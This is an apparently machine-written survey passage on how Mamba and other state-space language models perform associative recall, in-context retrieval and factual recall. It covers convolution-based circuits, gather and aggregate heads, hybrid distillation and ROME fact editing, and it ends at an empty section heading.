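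The convolution serves the same function in other architectures. *Revisiting associative recall in modern recurrent models* reports that a one-layer transformer, which normally fails at recall, solves it when a convolution is added. In *2Mamba2Furious* (2026), which rebuilds Mamba-2 from plain linear attention, a two-token convolution gave a large gain, and widening it to three or four tokens added little.

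Arora and colleagues also patched inside the layer to find out where the convolution takes the key. In nine of the ten Mamba models with more than negligible performance, the lower layer's convolution carried "owl" past its value, "3", to the next key, "elk". This is unexpected, because in a transformer "owl" would turn up at "3". The SSM can still store "owl" and "3" together, since a four-token filter at "elk" covers "2", "owl", "3" and "elk". A two-token filter at "elk" doesn't reach back to "owl", so a layer with that filter must join the pair at the value.

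A convolution that mixes every token within its reach can also cause problems. In *Achilles' Heel of Mamba*, Chen et al. (2025) attribute limitations they found on synthetic data to the nonlinear convolution rather than the SSM, because the convolution fuses neighbouring tokens asymmetrically. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification Circuit in Mamba* describes mixing outside toy models too, with convolutions that shift names one position forward.

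### What one layer can do in principle

Huang, Sarabia and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Input Selectivity in Mamba*, approached the question from the other side and worked out by hand which weights would let a single layer solve multi-query recall exactly. They found three solutions:

- In Mamba, a nonlinear two-token convolution joins each key to its value and filters out useless neighbours, such as a value and the key after it. The write vector B then puts each value in a column of the state reserved for its key, and the read vector C picks the column that matches the query.
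- Mamba-2 has separate convolutions for the input, B and C. The layer can delay B by one token and leave the other two alone, so that at "3" it writes the value "3" under the key "owl". This needs far fewer dimensions. The state size grows with the logarithm of the number of keys, whereas in the Mamba solution it equals the number of keys.
- A layer with a non-selective SSM can't choose where to write or what to read. It stores the pairs in separate groups of channels, and the gate lets through only the group that matches the query. The price is a much wider model.

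The last solution is surprising because recall looks like the obvious use for selectivity, but the gate can do the selecting instead. Koren and colleagues' ablation shows that the gate isn't necessary either, as long as B and C depend on the token. All three solutions use the convolution.

Huang and colleagues then trained models of many sizes on 4 to 32 keys. The sizes derived in their proofs predicted reasonably well which models reached 100% accuracy. This supports using the proofs to estimate how large a model needs to be, but it doesn't show that the trained models found the solutions used in the proofs. They say explicitly that other solutions may exist.

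### A hash table in the state

Koren and colleagues looked for the solution that training actually finds. They started from a stripped-down Mamba layer with no gate, decay or nonlinearity, which amounts to linear attention after a convolution, and described a recall circuit in seven stages:

1. Embedding. Each token becomes a vector of D numbers.
2. Copy and shift. The input projection makes two copies of the vector, and the convolution delays one of them by a token. At "3", the SSM receives the vectors for "owl" and "3" side by side.
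3. Keys and queries. B reads the delayed copy and C reads the current one, and both compress what they read to N numbers, the state size.
4. Writing. The layer adds the outer product of the pair and the compressed key to its state, as in any linear-attention memory.
5. Matching. At the second "owl", C is nearly identical to the key that the layer stored at "3" and nearly orthogonal to the others, so the state returns approximately the pair "owl", "3".
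6. Selection. The output projection drops the key half of the pair and keeps the value half.
7. Decoding. The model compares the result with the embedding of every token in the vocabulary, and "3" has the highest score.

If D and N both equal the vocabulary size V, each token can have its own dimension and the circuit makes no errors. For a vocabulary of 1,024, the table of keys and values would then have more than a million entries. The circuit works with far fewer entries because random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly orthogonal. By the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, a linear map can reduce V mutually orthogonal vectors to a number of dimensions proportional to (log V)/ε² without changing any dot product by more than ε.

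Koren and colleagues call such a map a linear hash function, and the state a hash table. Like an ordinary hash table, the layer replaces long keys with short codes and accepts some collisions. An ordinary hash table keeps each entry in one slot, but the layer spreads every pair across the whole state, and each stored pair slightly disturbs the retrieval of all the others.

### How large the state has to be

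The size of that disturbance determines how much the layer can recall. Two random codes with N dimensions typically have a dot product of about 1/√N, so at retrieval a stored pair with the wrong key comes back at about 1/√N of its strength. Its value adds about 1/√D of that, or 1/√(ND), to the score of an unrelated token. The errors have random signs, so F stored facts produce noise of about √(F/(ND)), while the correct token scores about 1.

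The correct token has to beat the highest-scoring wrong one, and the largest of V random errors is about √(2 ln V) times the typical error. Recall therefore works if

ND > 2F ln V

so state size times embedding size must grow in proportion to the number of facts times the logarithm of the vocabulary. Koren and colleagues' fuller formula gives the probability of a correct answer:

p ≈ Φ( √(ND / (aF + N)) − √(2 ln V) )

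Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and a is 1 for a single query and about 5/4 for several queries. The extra N in the denominator accounts for the noise in decoding the right value, which remains even when the key matches perfectly.

For a multi-query task with 16 facts and a vocabulary of 1,024, a layer with N = 16 and D = 64 should answer about 95% of queries correctly. Here ND is 1,024 and aF + N is 20 + 16 = 36, so the square root of their ratio is 5.33. Subtracting √(2 ln 1,024) = 3.72 leaves 1.61, and Φ(1.61) is 0.95. Doubling the number of facts lowers the prediction to 71%, while doubling the vocabulary lowers it only to 92%. Halving the embedding size D lowers it to 52%.

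They also proved a lower bound for any recurrent model, using an information argument like the one for copying. The required state again grows as the number of facts times the log of the vocabulary size, so a better circuit could reduce memory only by a constant factor, though perhaps a large one. In the example, each of the 16 values comes from the half of the vocabulary reserved for values, so it takes 9 bits to specify. The layer uses 1,024 numbers to store these 144 bits.

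### Testing the circuit in trained models

A trained model could implement this circuit with very different weights from those of the ideal version. For example, rotating the embedding and undoing the rotation in the next matrix leaves the output unchanged. Koren and colleagues therefore multiplied the weight matrices together into two combined matrices that such rotations don't affect. One shows which tokens the layer compares, and the other shows which tokens it outputs. If the model uses this circuit, the layer should compare the current token with the token before each stored value and output only the value. The matrices of a trained linear Mamba matched this layout almost exactly, with all other blocks close to zero. The blocks expected to be non-zero had a more complicated pattern than the ideal circuit's identity matrix, which Koren and colleagues attribute to the model distinguishing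 keys from values.

The raw state looks like random numbers. Projecting one side of it through the key weights and the other through the value weights translated it back into vocabulary space. The result was a table with keys along one axis, values along the other, and bright entries at the pairs from the context.

This also separates their circuit from the one that Huang and colleagues proposed for Mamba. If each column of the state belonged to a single key, decoding the values alone would be enough to read it. In the trained models, both sides needed decoding. The efficiency differs as well. Koren and colleagues report that a one-layer Mamba with N = 32 and D = 64 can perfectly solve a task with 512 possible keys, far more than it has columns. (Only some of the 512 keys appear in any one sequence, whereas the proof by Huang and colleagues makes room for the whole key set.)

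To test the formula, they trained layers with many combinations of N and D. The accuracies were close to the predicted curve, and full Mamba layers followed it too if a is about half as large. They fitted that value to the data instead of deriving it, so for full Mamba layers the theory predicts the shape of the curve but not its exact position. In larger tests, with vocabularies of up to 50,000 and contexts of up to 4,000 tokens, accuracy fell somewhat faster with vocabulary size than predicted, with slopes between 1.18 and 1.56 instead of 1. All these figures are for the best of several random seeds, so they show what a layer can learn rather than what it usually learns.

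Adding layers had a similar effect to enlarging the state. One layer with N = 12, two with N = 6, three with N = 4 and four with N = 3 all scored about 38%. This is hard to reconcile with Arora and colleagues' finding that a single layer performs the whole task even when a second is available. Arora and colleagues may have used layers large enough for one to suffice, while Koren and colleagues deliberately made theirs too small.

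The evidence from pretrained models is much weaker. Koren and colleagues tested Mamba-2 models with 370 million to 2.7 billion parameters on lists of random eight-letter keys paired with five-digit values. Accuracy fell as the lists got longer. The largest model did best, but accuracy did not consistently increase with size among the smaller ones. These results fit the theory, but also almost any other theory of limited memory.

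### Replacing an old value

In all these tasks each key appears once. In ordinary text a key can recur with different values, and a model often needs the latest one ("the door is open", and later "the door is closed"). Koren and colleagues tested this by repeating each key with different values and asking for the last one. A single linear layer did no better than guessing among the values stored under the key, because it adds them all up in the same place. Two layers solved the problem. Koren and colleagues attribute this to the lower layer reading out the old value and the upper one writing the difference between old and new. If so, the two layers together had learned to apply the delta rule, even though neither has a mechanism for erasing.

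Unlike these layers, which had no decay, a full Mamba layer can forget. Huang and colleagues studied how it does so with a task in which the model must keep the fifth token of a random sequence of 50. A selective SSM that received position information solved it perfectly, while a non-selective one scored 8%. In trained selective models, the decay factor was mostly near 0 before the target token, which clears the state, and mostly near 1 from then on, which preserves it.

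This control is too coarse for replacing a single value, because a large step size clears a channel for all keys at once. Huang and colleagues proposed a variant whose step size varies along the state dimension instead, so the layer can clear the column for one key and leave the rest alone. They proved that one such layer can always return what followed the latest occurrence of a token. In training, the variant matched or outperformed standard Mamba at every size they tried.

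Researchers have also looked for forgetting in models trained on ordinary multi-query recall. In a 2025 workshop paper, *How does Mamba perform associative recall?*, Le Corre, Huang and Bietti probed a simplified Mamba on a small-vocabulary version of the task. According to Koren and colleagues, they identified write, read and forget behaviours. Writing and reading correspond to stages of the hashing circuit. Forgetting can't be essential when every key is unique, because accuracy stayed at 100% with the decay fixed at 1.

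### Is it induction?

Arora and colleagues use the word "induction" in two ways. They conclude from their experiment on whole layers that most SSMs do not solve recall by induction, but after patching inside the layer they conclude that Mamba does, because the convolution first associates the key with its value and the SSM then retrieves the value.

The name seems reasonable because these are the same two steps as in a transformer, even though both are in one block.

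A transformer's first head writes its result to the residual stream, where later layers can use it and researchers can patch it, but in Mamba the intermediate result exists only inside the block. Someone who looked for induction in the usual place, the residual stream at the value, would find nothing and might conclude that the model doesn't do it. The learning process may also differ, since *Revisiting associative recall in modern recurrent models* found no clear sign in recurrent models of the sudden drop in loss that accompanies the formation of induction heads in transformers.

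"Induction" is therefore a reasonable name for the algorithm, as long as one also says where it happens. Arora and colleagues used a second task, Associative Treecall, to show that the architecture doesn't fix this location. In this task, a random grammar generates strings of nested phrases, and the model has to name the head of the phrase that a given symbol belongs to. The two symbols can be several tokens apart, as in "Anna, who lives in Leeds, has a red key", so a fixed shift of one or two positions is not enough to connect them.

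Mamba matched or beat every other architecture on this task. With its convolution, it again retrieved the answer in one layer. Without the convolution, it still scored 93.4%, compared with 92.2% for Based, and patching now restored the answer mainly at the value. This version had learned two-layer induction, in which an SSM did what the first head does in a transformer.

Some of these high scores come from memorisation, because the vocabulary has only 20 symbols and the grammar makes some answers more likely than others. Arora and colleagues withheld a fifth of the possible question–answer pairs from training. Even the attention model scored only 68.1% on the withheld pairs, compared with 95.6% on the pairs included in training, and Mamba relied on memorisation more than the other models did. The patching results were largely the same for both sets of pairs.

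It remains unclear how the one-layer version connects tokens beyond the reach of its convolution, since the patches inside the layer covered only the simple task. This matters for pretrained models because a key such as a surname or phone number often spans several tokens. Arora and colleagues suggest that the two-layer route may explain the induction-like mechanisms others have found in pretrained models, such as gather-and-aggregate heads.

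## How pretrained Mamba models retrieve from their context

A model trained on ordinary text often has to retrieve something several tokens long from an unpredictable place, which is harder than the recall tasks for small models. *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models* (Bick, Xing and Gu, 2025) studies how three models with seven or eight billion parameters do this. Llama-3.1-8B is a transformer, Falcon-Mamba-7B is built from Mamba-1 layers, and Llamba-8B is a Mamba-2 model distilled from (trained to imitate) Llama.

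They focused on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering 57 subjects, because SSMs do much worse on it than on other tests of knowledge unless they train for much longer. The difference could come from the format. On MMLU, the model has to give the letter of the right option, while the other tests compare the probabilities it gives to the full text of each answer. MMLU therefore requires the model to know the answer and also to look up its letter in the prompt.

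### Gather heads and aggregate heads

One of the paper's examples asks for the central node of a wireless network. The options, each on its own line, are "A. WPA", "B. Access Point", "C. WAP" and "D. Access Port". Llama finds the letter with two kinds of attention head:

- A gather head condenses a segment into its last token. At the newline after "Access Point", head 22 of layer 16 attends to the tokens of that line and adds a summary of them to the newline's residual stream. It does the same for the other options.
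- An aggregate head picks among these summaries. At the end of the prompt, head 24 of layer 17 attends mainly to the newline of the correct option and copies its content, which leads the model to answer "B".

Earlier work had described similar heads in Chinchilla, a transformer with 70 billion parameters, for multiple-choice questions. Bick and colleagues argue that these heads belong to a general retrieval mechanism, and that Mamba models have it too. In Mamba-1, each channel counts as a head because it has its own hidden-attention matrix.

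The division of labour resembles induction, except that a gather head collects a whole segment and not just one neighbouring token.

### Isolating the heads

Bick and colleagues located the heads in four steps:

1. They removed layers from the end of each model, one after another. Scores on the knowledge tests fell steadily, but MMLU accuracy hardly changed until the removal of one particular layer made it collapse. For Llama, the smallest model before the collapse had 18 of the original 32 layers.
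2. They removed single layers from this minimal model, restoring each before removing the next. MMLU accuracy depended heavily on the last two layers, which had little effect on the knowledge scores.
3. They zeroed individual heads in those two layers to find the critical ones, and then removed all the others.
4. They masked the remaining heads so that a gather head could read only within each segment and an aggregate head could read only the segments' last tokens. In the Mamba models, this means masking the hidden attention.

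All three models kept their MMLU accuracy under the mask, so the hypothesised pattern is sufficient for these heads to function. The table shows MMLU accuracy in percent when only the critical heads remain in the last two layers, where guessing would give 25%.

| Minimal model | Critical heads in the two layers | Both kept | Gather removed | Aggregate removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
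| Llama-3.1-8B | 1 and 1 | 66.3 | 24.4 | 25.6 | 25.6 |
| Llamba-8B | 1 and 2 | 58.9 | 42.2 | 38.0 | 29.8 |
| Falcon-Mamba-7B | 4 and 4 | 52.3 | 35.9 | 39.4 | 25.0 |

Falcon-Mamba has 8,192 channels per layer, so four per layer is about 0.05% of them. But both Mamba models stay well above chance when they lose only their gather heads or only their aggregate heads, whereas Llama falls to chance.

Bick and colleagues go too far in concluding that MMLU mainly measures retrieval. Their evidence is that the minimal Llama showed hardly any measurable knowledge, averaging only 39% on the knowledge tests, compared with about 68% for the full model and about 33% for guessing. But a model can't pick the right letter 66% of the time without knowledge of which option is right, however well it retrieves letters. The minimal Llama must still have had that knowledge, and was probably just unable to use it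 to predict whole answers.

A comparison on the full Llama gives better evidence that the format matters. ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, has a version that scores answer texts and a conversational version in which the model writes its answer. Disabling 20 retrieval heads lowered the score from 54.9% to 47.3% on the text version and from 84.3% to 49.3% on the conversational version. Both versions use the same questions, so lost knowledge can't explain why the second drop was larger.

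### Why Mamba's heads are weaker

In the hidden attention of the Mamba models, the aggregate heads put weight on the right newlines but also on neighbouring tokens, and the gather heads put weight on tokens from other options. Bick and colleagues attribute these smooth attention patterns to the compressed state.

The update equations suggest more specific reasons. Without a softmax, a head cannot turn a moderate difference between scores into a large difference between weights. A newline and the token before it also decay by almost the same amount by the end of the prompt, and the short convolution has already mixed the earlier token into the newline. To separate them, the layer needs very different write strengths or keys for adjacent tokens. Gathering has a similar problem at the start of a line. A head can exclude the previous option only by letting its state decay there, and if the decay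 is incomplete, some of that option stays in the state.

A model can compensate for imprecise heads by using several whose errors differ. Llama's minimal model reached 98% of the full model's MMLU score with one aggregate head. Llamba needed two heads to reach 95%, and Falcon-Mamba needed four to reach 86%.

Disabling heads in the full models gave a similar result. Bick and colleagues ranked the heads by how much a model needed them for associative recall from a small dictionary. Without its top 20 heads, Llama fell from 68.1% to 38.1% on MMLU, while Llamba-8B fell only from 60.7% to 59.0%. But the smaller Llamba-3B lost ten points without its top ten heads, more than the seven points that a transformer of similar size lost.

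### Putting attention back

If the weakness of SSMs is aggregation, adding one attention layer to a recurrent model should help more in the right place than elsewhere. To test this, Bick and colleagues built another Mamba-2 copy of Llama. They trained each Mamba-2 block separately to reproduce the output of the corresponding Llama layer from Llama's activations, then assembled the blocks without further training. The copy scored 64% on the knowledge tests, close to Llama's 69%, but only 33% on MMLU, compared with Llama's 67%.

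They then swapped the original Llama layers back in, one at a time. Most swaps did little or lowered the score, but restoring layer 17 raised MMLU accuracy from 33% to 50%. Restoring only head 24 of that layer raised it to 44%, and adding head 27 brought it to 50%. Restoring layer 16, which contains the gather head, gave no such improvement, so the recurrent version of gathering was apparently good enough.

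One layer closed half of the gap, and the other half remains unexplained. The experiment also does not show that Mamba-2 cannot aggregate, because Llamba-8B has the same architecture and reached 60.7% on MMLU after its layers were trained together. The separately trained blocks only had to match Llama's activations on average, and a block can do that while poorly matching a small component that the answer depends on.

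Hybrid models such as Zamba2-7B, which has six Mamba-2 layers for every attention layer, allow a test without such an artificial copy. Bick and colleagues chose nine attention heads that mattered for MMLU and zeroed the last row of their attention matrices. The heads could then no longer read earlier tokens from the last position of the prompt, but they could still gather at every other position. MMLU accuracy fell from 64.3% to 34.9%, while the knowledge average stayed at about 70%. The intact Mamba-2 layers did not make up for the loss, which suggests that the model had learned to aggregate mostly through attention. *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval* (Michalak and Abreu, 2025) reports an even stronger dependence on attention in two other hybrid families.

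### Retrieval-aware distillation

In *Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids*, the same group (Bick, Xing and Gu, 2026) used these findings to develop a method for building hybrids. They removed the attention heads of Llama-3.2-1B one at a time and measured the effect on the dictionary task. They then kept the most important heads, replaced the others with Mamba-2-style recurrent heads, and trained the resulting model to imitate the original. The table gives accuracy in percent. SWDE tests how well a model extracts facts from web pages.

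| Attention heads kept | Dictionary task | SWDE | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 512 | 13.2 | 27.7 | 39.2 |
| 10 of 512 | 99.0 | 71.1 | 42.1 |
| 20 of 512 | 99.3 | 72.5 | 43.0 |
| Original Llama | 99.3 | 78.6 | 46.0 |

With ten attention heads, 2% of the original model's, the hybrid reached 95% of the original's average score on five retrieval-heavy tests. Its knowledge scores were about the same with or without attention. Which heads are kept matters more than how many. Hybrids that kept three whole attention layers (96 heads) reached between 82% and 95.5% of the original's retrieval average, depending on which layers they kept.

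MMLU improved by only three points with ten attention heads. The model without attention had about two thirds of Llama's margin over guessing, even though it could hardly do the dictionary task. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that MMLU mainly tests retrieval, at least for models of this size.

Bick and colleagues also checked where retrieval takes place in the hybrid with 20 attention heads and 492 heads converted to recurrent ones. They called a head critical if removing it lowered accuracy on the dictionary task to below 70%. Eleven of the 20 attention heads were critical, but only 5 of the 492 recurrent heads were. Some difference was to be expected, since they had kept those attention heads for their importance to this task.

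Ablating just one of the five exceptions, recurrent head 22 of layer 9, lowered accuracy to 1.6%, about as low as ablating the most important attention heads. Reducing the dimension of the recurrent state from 64 to 8 lowered accuracy on the dictionary task from 99.3% to 90.0%, and reducing it to 4 lowered accuracy to 72.6%. Retrieval in this hybrid therefore still depends partly on its recurrent heads, although the ablations don't show what those heads contribute.

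### Deciding what to write

Even a precise aggregate head can't retrieve an answer that the state doesn't contain. A recurrent layer sets how strongly to write each token into the state as it arrives, before it is clear what will matter later. Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026), in *Beyond State Capacity*, tested how well Mamba-2 models do this. They gave two models, with 8 and 7.3 billion parameters, a person's name followed by a phonebook containing that person's number. Because the name came first, the models only had to keep ten digits.

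Accuracy still fell as the phonebook got longer. Inserting the word "target" before the right entry more than doubled the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on long phonebooks. A fixed state size can't explain this improvement, because the amount to remember was the same with or without the word.

Yarden and colleagues traced the effect to the step size. Patching the step sizes at the ten digits from the run with the flag into the run without it raised accuracy almost to that of the flagged run. The reverse patch lowered accuracy to that of the unflagged run. Multiplying the original step sizes at these digits by a constant made retrieval nearly perfect, but this requires knowing in advance which entry is correct.

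The model gets the step sizes wrong because it identifies the right entry too late. Each layer computes its step size from the current token's representation, so it can favour the right entry only after earlier layers have marked it as relevant. A probe could tell the target from the other entries after one or two layers with the flag, but its accuracy levelled off only after nearly ten without it. Without the flag, the step sizes reflected the difference several layers after that. Yarden and colleagues found by cumulative patching that the step sizes matter most in the early and middle layers. Some of these layers write to their state before their step sizes reflect which entry is relevant.

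This is a different fault from imprecise aggregation, and a model can have both. MMLU also puts the question before the options, so late recognition may contribute to Mamba's low scores there, though neither group tested this.

### One mechanism or two

Arora and colleagues found that small Mamba models retrieved in one layer while transformers needed two, which seems to contradict the claim that transformers and SSMs share a retrieval mechanism. Bick and colleagues' explanation is that shallow models trained on synthetic tasks may learn mechanisms that don't carry over to pretrained language models.

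A more specific explanation is that the short convolution spans only four tokens. It can join a key to a neighbouring value, but an option in MMLU can be much longer, so an SSM in an earlier layer has to gather the option's information. The small Mamba models that learned to retrieve without a convolution also used two layers.

The evidence for a shared mechanism is also weaker than it would be if the three models were independent. Llamba's gather and aggregate heads are in layers 16 and 17, the same layers as Llama's, but Llamba may have copied the mechanism, because one stage of its training fits each layer's token-mixing matrix to Llama's attention matrix. Falcon-Mamba is therefore the only evidence of the three that a recurrent model can learn a similar mechanism on its own.

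The two steps do not always occur together either. In *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models*, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to connect words in descriptions of a scene with the same words in speech. Zeroing the aggregate heads made the correct word clearly harder to predict, but zeroing the gather heads did no harm. In this task, a single token carries the information, so there is little to gather. Mamba-2 models behaved similarly, but heads were zeroed only in the transformers.

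Activation patching in Falcon-Mamba could settle the question. One would run the same question twice, swapping the letters of two options in the second run, and patch the residual stream from one run into the other at the newline tokens, between the gather and aggregate layers. If the answer changes to the other letter, the model has gathered the letters at the newlines. If only a patch at the final token does so, the model has already retrieved the answer directly. Repeating the test with options short enough for the convolution to span would show whether the route depends on distance.

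### What pruning can and cannot show

Pruning exaggerates how much depends on a single head. The drop from 66% to 25% on MMLU was measured in the pruned model, the minimal Llama, where no layer follows layer 17, so nothing can compensate for a missing aggregate head. In the full model, accuracy on a dictionary of 20 pairs fell from 85.6% to 76% without the gather head and to 62% without the aggregate head, so both heads matter there too.

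Removing the last layers also gives the output stage representations that it never received in training, so a score can collapse because the output stage can no longer decode the answer. *Understanding Performance Collapse in Layer-Pruned Large Language Models via Decision Representation Transitions* (2026) connects such collapses on multiple-choice tests with a transition in how the model represents its decision. Still, the general split between retrieval and knowledge recurs in newer models. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) reports that the hybrid Qwen3.5-9B, cut from 32 layers to 24, kept 94% of its retrieval performance but only 47% of its performance on knowledge tests.

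The choice of test also affects which layers look important. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) used the dictionary task on the full Llama-3.1-8B and found that removing a single layer badly hurt retrieval only when it was one of the first few. A space at the end of the prompt also affected how many pairs Bick and colleagues needed to identify individual retrieval heads. Without the space, 20 to 30 pairs were enough, but with it they needed much longer dictionaries.

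They also warn that their pruning procedure can miss the connection between the gather and aggregate layers when the two are not adjacent. Mamba-1 poses a further problem because each layer has thousands of channels, and very different sets of them can prove necessary. In a needle test on Mamba-1 2.8B, *A Circuit, Not The Circuit* (2026) found that removing a suspected set of channels reduced retrieval to zero, but so did removing a comparison set with similarly strong activations.

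## Factual recall in Mamba-2.8B

When a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is located in" with "Paris", the fact has to come from its weights, because the prompt doesn't contain it. By the time Mamba appeared, researchers had a fairly detailed account of how GPT-style transformers do this, mainly from Meng and colleagues (2022) and Geva and colleagues (2023). In the early and middle layers, feed-forward networks (MLPs), which process each token separately, add facts about the tower to the residual stream at "Tower", the last token of the subject. In later layers, attention at the final token of the prompt, "in", picks out the fact needed to complete the sentence.

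Mamba has neither attention layers nor MLPs, so it could recall facts quite differently than a transformer does. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024) used four experiments to look for the same pattern in Mamba-2.8B. They also ran the first three on Pythia-2.8B.

### An early site and a late site

The first experiment used activation patching, which in work on facts often goes by the name of causal tracing. The clean prompt was, for example, "Michael Jordan professionally played", which the model continues with "basketball". In a second run, Pelé replaced Jordan and the answer changed to "soccer". Sharma and colleagues then patched one activation at a time into the second run and measured how much of the lost probability of "basketball" came back:

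indirect effect = (p patched − p second run) / (p clean − p second run)

If "basketball" has a probability of 0.80 in the clean run, 0.05 in the second run and 0.35 after patching, the indirect effect is (0.35 − 0.05)/(0.80 − 0.05) = 0.40.

Across 400 facts from six relations, patching the residual stream had strong effects at two sites. One is the final token in the upper layers, which is unsurprising because a patch there restores almost the entire computation. The more informative site is the last subject token in the early and middle layers, as in GPT models. Up to layer 46 of 64, only patches at the last subject token have much effect. After that, the effect at the final token jumps to 1. The division between layers is less sharp in Pythia.

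Sharma and colleagues next patched the parts of the Mamba block in windows of ten layers. The table compares the results with the usual pattern in transformers.

| Patched activation | Last subject token, early to middle layers | Final token, late layers |
|---|---|---|
| Mamba, SSM output | little effect | strong |
| Mamba, gate | weak | weaker still |
| Mamba, whole block output | strong | strong |
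| Transformer, attention output | little effect | strong |
| Transformer, MLP output | strong | little effect |

The SSM output behaves like attention, but no part of Mamba has a strong effect only at the early site, as the MLP does in a transformer. To find out which part fills the MLP's role, the researchers restored the clean residual stream at the last subject token while holding one part of the later blocks at its values from the second run. In the layers before about 27, holding the block output weakened the effect of the restoration most, followed by the gate and then the SSM output. They conclude that the output projection matters most at the early site.

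That conclusion is doubtful, because holding the block output also blocks everything that the SSM and the gate contribute. Sharma and colleagues tried to correct for this by subtracting the separate effects of the SSM output and the gate from the effect of the block output, and a clear effect remained at the early site. But the block multiplies the SSM output by the gate, so their separate effects need not add up to their combined effect. Suppose a channel's SSM output and gate are 2 and 3 in the clean run and 1 and 1 in the other. Restoring both raises the product from 1 to 6, a gain of 5, while restoring only the SSM output gains 1 and restoring only the gate gains 2. The remaining 2 comes from restoring both together, not from the output projection, which is the same fixed matrix in both runs. Mamba's nearest equivalent of an MLP at the early site may therefore be the product of the SSM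 output and the gate.

### Rewriting a fact

The second experiment used ROME (rank-one model editing), which Meng and colleagues developed for GPT models, to change facts stored in the model. ROME treats a weight matrix W as an associative memory that returns a value v for a key k, so that Wk = v. This is like the memory in a recurrent state, except that the contents of W are set during training and stay fixed while the model processes text.

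Take the prompt "Emmanuel Macron is the President of" and suppose the new answer should be "England". The key k* is the input that W receives at the last subject token. Gradient descent finds a value v* that makes the model answer "England" when it replaces the output of W there, with a penalty for unrelated changes (Joe Biden should remain president of the United States). The edit then needs a matrix Δ for which (W + Δ)k* = v*, or

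Δk* = r, with r = v* − Wk*

Many matrices satisfy this. ROME takes the one that least disturbs what W returns for its older keys, measured by the sum of ‖Δkᵢ‖² over those keys. If C is the sum of all the products kᵢkᵢᵀ, the solution is

Δ = r (C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

This is a column times a row, so it has rank one. If C is the identity matrix and k* has length 1, it reduces to rk*ᵀ, which is the delta rule at full write strength. ROME therefore updates the weights roughly as DeltaNet updates its state, but with a correction for overlapping keys.

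To see what the correction does, suppose that four of a layer's five old keys are (1, 0), the fifth is (0, 1), and the new key is (1, 1). Then C has 4 and 1 on its diagonal, and Δ is r times the row (0.2, 0.8). The edit changes what the common key returns by 0.2r and what the rare one returns by 0.8r. The plain delta rule, scaled for the length of the new key, would change both by 0.5r. Summed over the five old keys, the squared changes are 0.80‖r‖² with the correction and 1.25‖r‖² with the plain rule. The old keys of a real model are unknown, so editors estimate C from a sample of text. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Park and Jo, 2026) explains this for MEMIT, a related method that edits many facts at once.

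ROME can edit three large projection matrices in a Mamba block: the one that feeds the short convolution and SSM, the one that produces the gate, and the output projection. Sharma and colleagues edited each of them in successive layers, using the first 2,000 records of CounterFact, a collection of false facts for testing edits. They scored whether the new answer became more likely than the old one (efficacy), whether this also held for paraphrases (generalisation), and whether similar subjects kept their own answers (specificity).

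Edits to any of the three matrices could succeed across a range of early to middle layers. Editing the output projection gave the best overall score. Edits to the output projection and the gate matrix worked less well after about layer 43, which fits the handover that patching had found. Edits to the gate matrix also failed abruptly at some middle layers, and edits to the SSM's input matrix generalised poorly in the early layers. The key can't be the reason, because the gate matrix reads the same input and its edits generalised well in those layers.

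Sharma and colleagues suggest that editing the output projection works best because early and late layers have separate roles. The block's equations offer a simpler explanation. An edit to the output projection adds r directly to the residual stream, and gradient descent can give r any direction. A change to the gate first passes through SiLU, which never returns less than about −0.28, and then multiplies the SSM output, so it has little effect in a channel where that output is near zero. A change to the SSM's input spreads over the next three tokens through the convolution and also alters step sizes, writes and reads. Gradient descent can partly compensate for these effects on the prompt used for optimisation, but the compensation may not carry over to paraphrases.

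### What a successful edit proves

Hase and colleagues had already shown for transformers that the places patching identifies are not necessarily the best places to edit. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge this, so their results don't establish that Mamba stores its facts in the output projections of its middle layers. In their own experiments, patching the SSM output at the last subject token did little, yet edits to the matrix that feeds the SSM worked in many layers. Park and Jo found that the relationship between patching effects and editing success depends on the model. In LLaDA, a diffusion language model, the two rose and fell together across the layers, with a rank correlation of 0.98. In Dream, another diffusion language model, they diverged after the early-to-middle layers.

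An edit can also work by suppressing the old fact instead of replacing it, as *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) reports for ROME and MEMIT edits in transformers. A single mask over the edited weights, trained on some edits, reversed over 70% of the others by removing excessive attention in later layers. When the mask was applied during editing, the success rate fell from 98% to 38%. Mamba has no attention layers, so it would be a good model for testing whether edits overwrite a fact or hide it through some other mechanism.

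The scores are also lenient. Efficacy only requires the new answer to be more probable than the old one, even if the model would output a third answer. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) cites work in which edits that had succeeded on the original prompt did worse on natural questions, in free-form answers and when edits were made one after another. In addition, 98% of CounterFact's answers are a single token with Llama-3's tokenizer. When Park and Jo edited in four-token answers, the success rate in Llama-3-8B fell from 98% to 89%. There is no comparable figure for Mamba.

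There appears to be no later study of editing or unlearning facts in SSMs or hybrid models. The closest work concerns "function vector" heads, whose outputs encode the task demonstrated by the examples in a prompt, such as naming a country's capital. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) found that in the hybrids Hymba-1.5B and Zamba2-1.2B these heads are mainly in the attention part, and that steering them helped most on tasks that draw on stored knowledge. Anyone editing facts in a hybrid would therefore have to consider both the attention and SSM parts, and the relation may be selected mainly in the attention part.

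### One matrix per relation

The third experiment asked how the model gets from a subject to a particular fact about it. Hernandez and colleagues had found that for some relations in transformers, a single linear formula can replace all of the remaining computation:

F(s) ≈ βJs + b

Here s is the vector at the subject's last token, and F(s) is the output from which the model predicts the answer. The matrix J contains the derivatives of F with respect to s, averaged over a few example facts. The term b is an offset, and β is a scaling factor. If the formula works for capitals, the same J and b turn the vector for France into "Paris" and the vector for Japan into "Tokyo".

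Sharma and colleagues estimated J and b from five examples per relation. The formula reproduced more than half of the model's correct answers for 10 of 26 factual relations in Mamba and for 11 in Pythia. It did poorly in both models on relations with many possible answers. These counts are favourable because the researchers had searched for the best layer, scaling and rank of J, yet most relations still failed the test. Simple decoding is therefore about equally common in the two models, but the counts provide little information about how either model decodes the other relations.

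### Blocking the flow between tokens

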